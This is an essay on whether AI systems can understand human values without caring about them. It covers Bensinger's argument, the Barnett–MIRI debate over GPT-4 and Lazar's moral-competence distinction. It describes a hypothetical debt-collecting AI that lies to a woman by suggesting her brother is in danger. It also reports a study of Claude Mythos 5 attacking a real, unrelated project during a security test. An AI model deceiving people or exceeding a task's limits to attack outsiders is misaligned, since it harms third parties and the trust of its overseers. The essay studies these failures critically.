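In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the distinction between knowing and caring to AI, in response to people who thought advanced AI would be safe almost automatically. They argued that a system clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to know what its makers meant, so it won't do something absurd like drugging everyone when asked to make people happy.

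Bensinger agreed that the system would know what people value. But its makers have to give it a goal at the start, when they don't fully understand human values and the system is too simple to work them out. Later it may understand those values better than they do, and realise that they would regret the goal they chose. It will still pursue that goal, because nothing it has learned about its makers gives it a reason to adopt their values instead. Any advice the finished system could give on how to build it would come too late for its makers to use.

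The usual calculation of expected value shows how this is possible. The system picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × R(o),

where P, the probability of outcome o, depends on what the system knows about people, and R, the reward, on what it wants.

Suppose a lender uses such a system to collect a £1,000 debt from the woman's brother, and R counts only the money recovered. The system could honestly ask the woman to pay, with a 30% chance of success, or send a message falsely suggesting that her brother is in danger, with a 60% chance. The honest request is worth 300 and the lie 600, so the system lies. If it learned more about how much she loves her brother and improved the message, the chance might rise to 70% and the value of lying to 700, so understanding her values better would only help it deceive her. If R also subtracted 500 for deceiving someone, even the improved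 lie would be worth only 200, and the system would make the honest request.

MIRI has compared such a system to people who learn about evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but still want what they wanted before.

Bensinger shows that a system could understand human values without caring about them, but not that real systems will turn out this way. The system he describes has a goal that someone wrote separately from its knowledge. In a language model, knowledge and behavioral tendencies develop together during training.

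In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, as applied to language models. Heylighen argues that an intelligent system needs values to solve the frame problem of picking out what is relevant, and that language models absorb such values from human text along with their knowledge. Heylighen also thinks language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, because natural selection gave living things that drive and language models do not have to keep themselves alive.

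The argument about relevance is only partly convincing. To find the right moment for his apology, the swindler has to notice everything that matters to his victim, so he too must understand her values well. He uses them to direct his attention, but they don't determine his goals. Still, Heylighen is right that knowledge and motivation need not be as separate in a trained model as they are in the formula. In Claude, for instance, patterns that represent emotions affect decisions, though not always for the better.

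### The debate over GPT-4

Ten years after Bensinger's essay, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* began a dispute over whether language models had weakened the older case for worry. Besides the problems of knowing human values and caring about them, Barnett discussed a third problem, specifying them in a form that people can use. A system that understands human values might still lie about them or say nothing. Solving the specification problem requires something that will openly say how good or bad any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to this, at least for outcomes described in text.

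Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected specification to be difficult too. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building but mentions only her distance from it, so the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In both stories, the instructions leave out things the person cares about. Because GPT-4 usually does what its user means, Barnett concluded that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested.

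Barnett summarized MIRI's side as answering that making a system care about what people value had always been by far the larger part of the problem. Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

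Barnett has the stronger argument about specification, because builders no longer have to list by hand everything that matters about rescuing someone's mother. But judgements as good as an average person's may not be a good enough target for a much more capable system. Such a system would search for the outcomes the judge rates highest, and might find strange ones that the judge rates highly by mistake. Barnett replied that it is unfair to demand better-than-human judgement now, when the old parables were about judgements any ordinary person would make.

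People who disagree about whether an AI cares about human values infer different things from its good behaviour. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may predict human morality without caring about it, but thinks it more likely that its training in good conduct has generalised, as a person's would. Bensinger's argument doesn't refute this, because it doesn't rule out that training might make a system care. Good behaviour is some evidence that training has done so, but it is weaker evidence if the system behaves well mostly when asked moral questions.

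### Judging a case and acting in one

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, which is acting on them. Someone can know exactly what they ought to do and not want to do it, or be bad at moral argument but reliably kind. Lazar's group has mostly tested analytical competence, and he admits that it may not be the best route to practical competence. He observes that people who want to become better rarely think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way. But an AI agent will meet far more situations than any list of rules could cover, so he expects it to need analytical competence to work out what the rules require.

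In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published evidence that AI systems can know what people value without caring about it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident from July, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried during a security test to attack a software project run by people unconnected to the test. The researchers replayed the situation in a simulation and added more and more information showing that the person in charge of the project was real and unrelated to the task. The model became more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked as often as before when allowed to continue the task. Several other models showed the same gap to a lesser extent.

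This looks like Bensinger's genie, but doesn't match it exactly. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often produced no reasoning about harm, or concluded on poor grounds that its target was simulated. A system that didn't care about harm would not need to conclude that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they did not test this. The model would then resemble someone who sincerely condemns gossip but repeats it at work. On either explanation, a model's answers to moral questions don't reliably predict what it will do during a task.

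Lazar also asks what competent machines would mean for sentimentalism, the family of theories that base morality on feelings. A system without feelings that judges moral cases well would be a counterexample to the claim that nobody can reach the right verdicts without feelings. Cima and colleagues had already rejected a similar claim because the psychopaths gave ordinary answers. But many sentimentalists hold that to judge an act wrong is to feel, or be disposed to feel, disapproval of it. They could accept that the machine gives the right verdicts and say, as Levy does of psychopaths, that it has only knowledge about morality. They could add that it learned those verdicts from people who had the feelings. Lazar also suggests that a model's moral judgements might depend on internal patterns that work like emotions. That might count in favour of sentimentalism, but only if the judgements get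 worse when researchers suppress the patterns.

### Whether a shared nature would close the gap

An outsider might know human values and not be moved by them, and relying on human beings, or on machines built to be very like them, would not remove that risk. Psychopaths and swindlers are human beings. Cima's 23 other offenders reacted normally to stress and judged the dilemmas much as the men without convictions did, yet over four fifths of them had committed murder or a sexual offence. Most had a personality disorder, so they were not typical people either, but ordinary people also act against values they understand. The woman, for example, may think it cruel to ignore her brother's calls and still ignore them for a week.

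A shared nature seems to make some concern for others more likely. Most people are moved to some degree by another person's suffering, perhaps partly because of the ancestral habit of feeling others' pain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Experience usually justifies assuming this about a stranger, but we have no comparable experience with a new kind of machine. People who act against their values also tend to feel guilty afterwards. When the woman finally answers the phone, her brother can tell her that she hurt him, and she may apologise and behave differently next time. If the machine that collects debts deceives her, she can complain to it, and it may produce an excellent apology. But unless her complaint affects its goals, she can only manage it, in Strawson's sense, by restricting what it can do or having someone retrain it.

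Lazar points out that courts, other accountable institutions and the disapproval of neighbours, as well as individual conscience, help keep people's conduct in line with values they hold only inconsistently. His group is exploring whether something similar could work for AI. Courts and neighbours influence people partly through fear of punishment and the wish to be liked, so designers would have to find out what, if anything, has a comparable effect on a machine.
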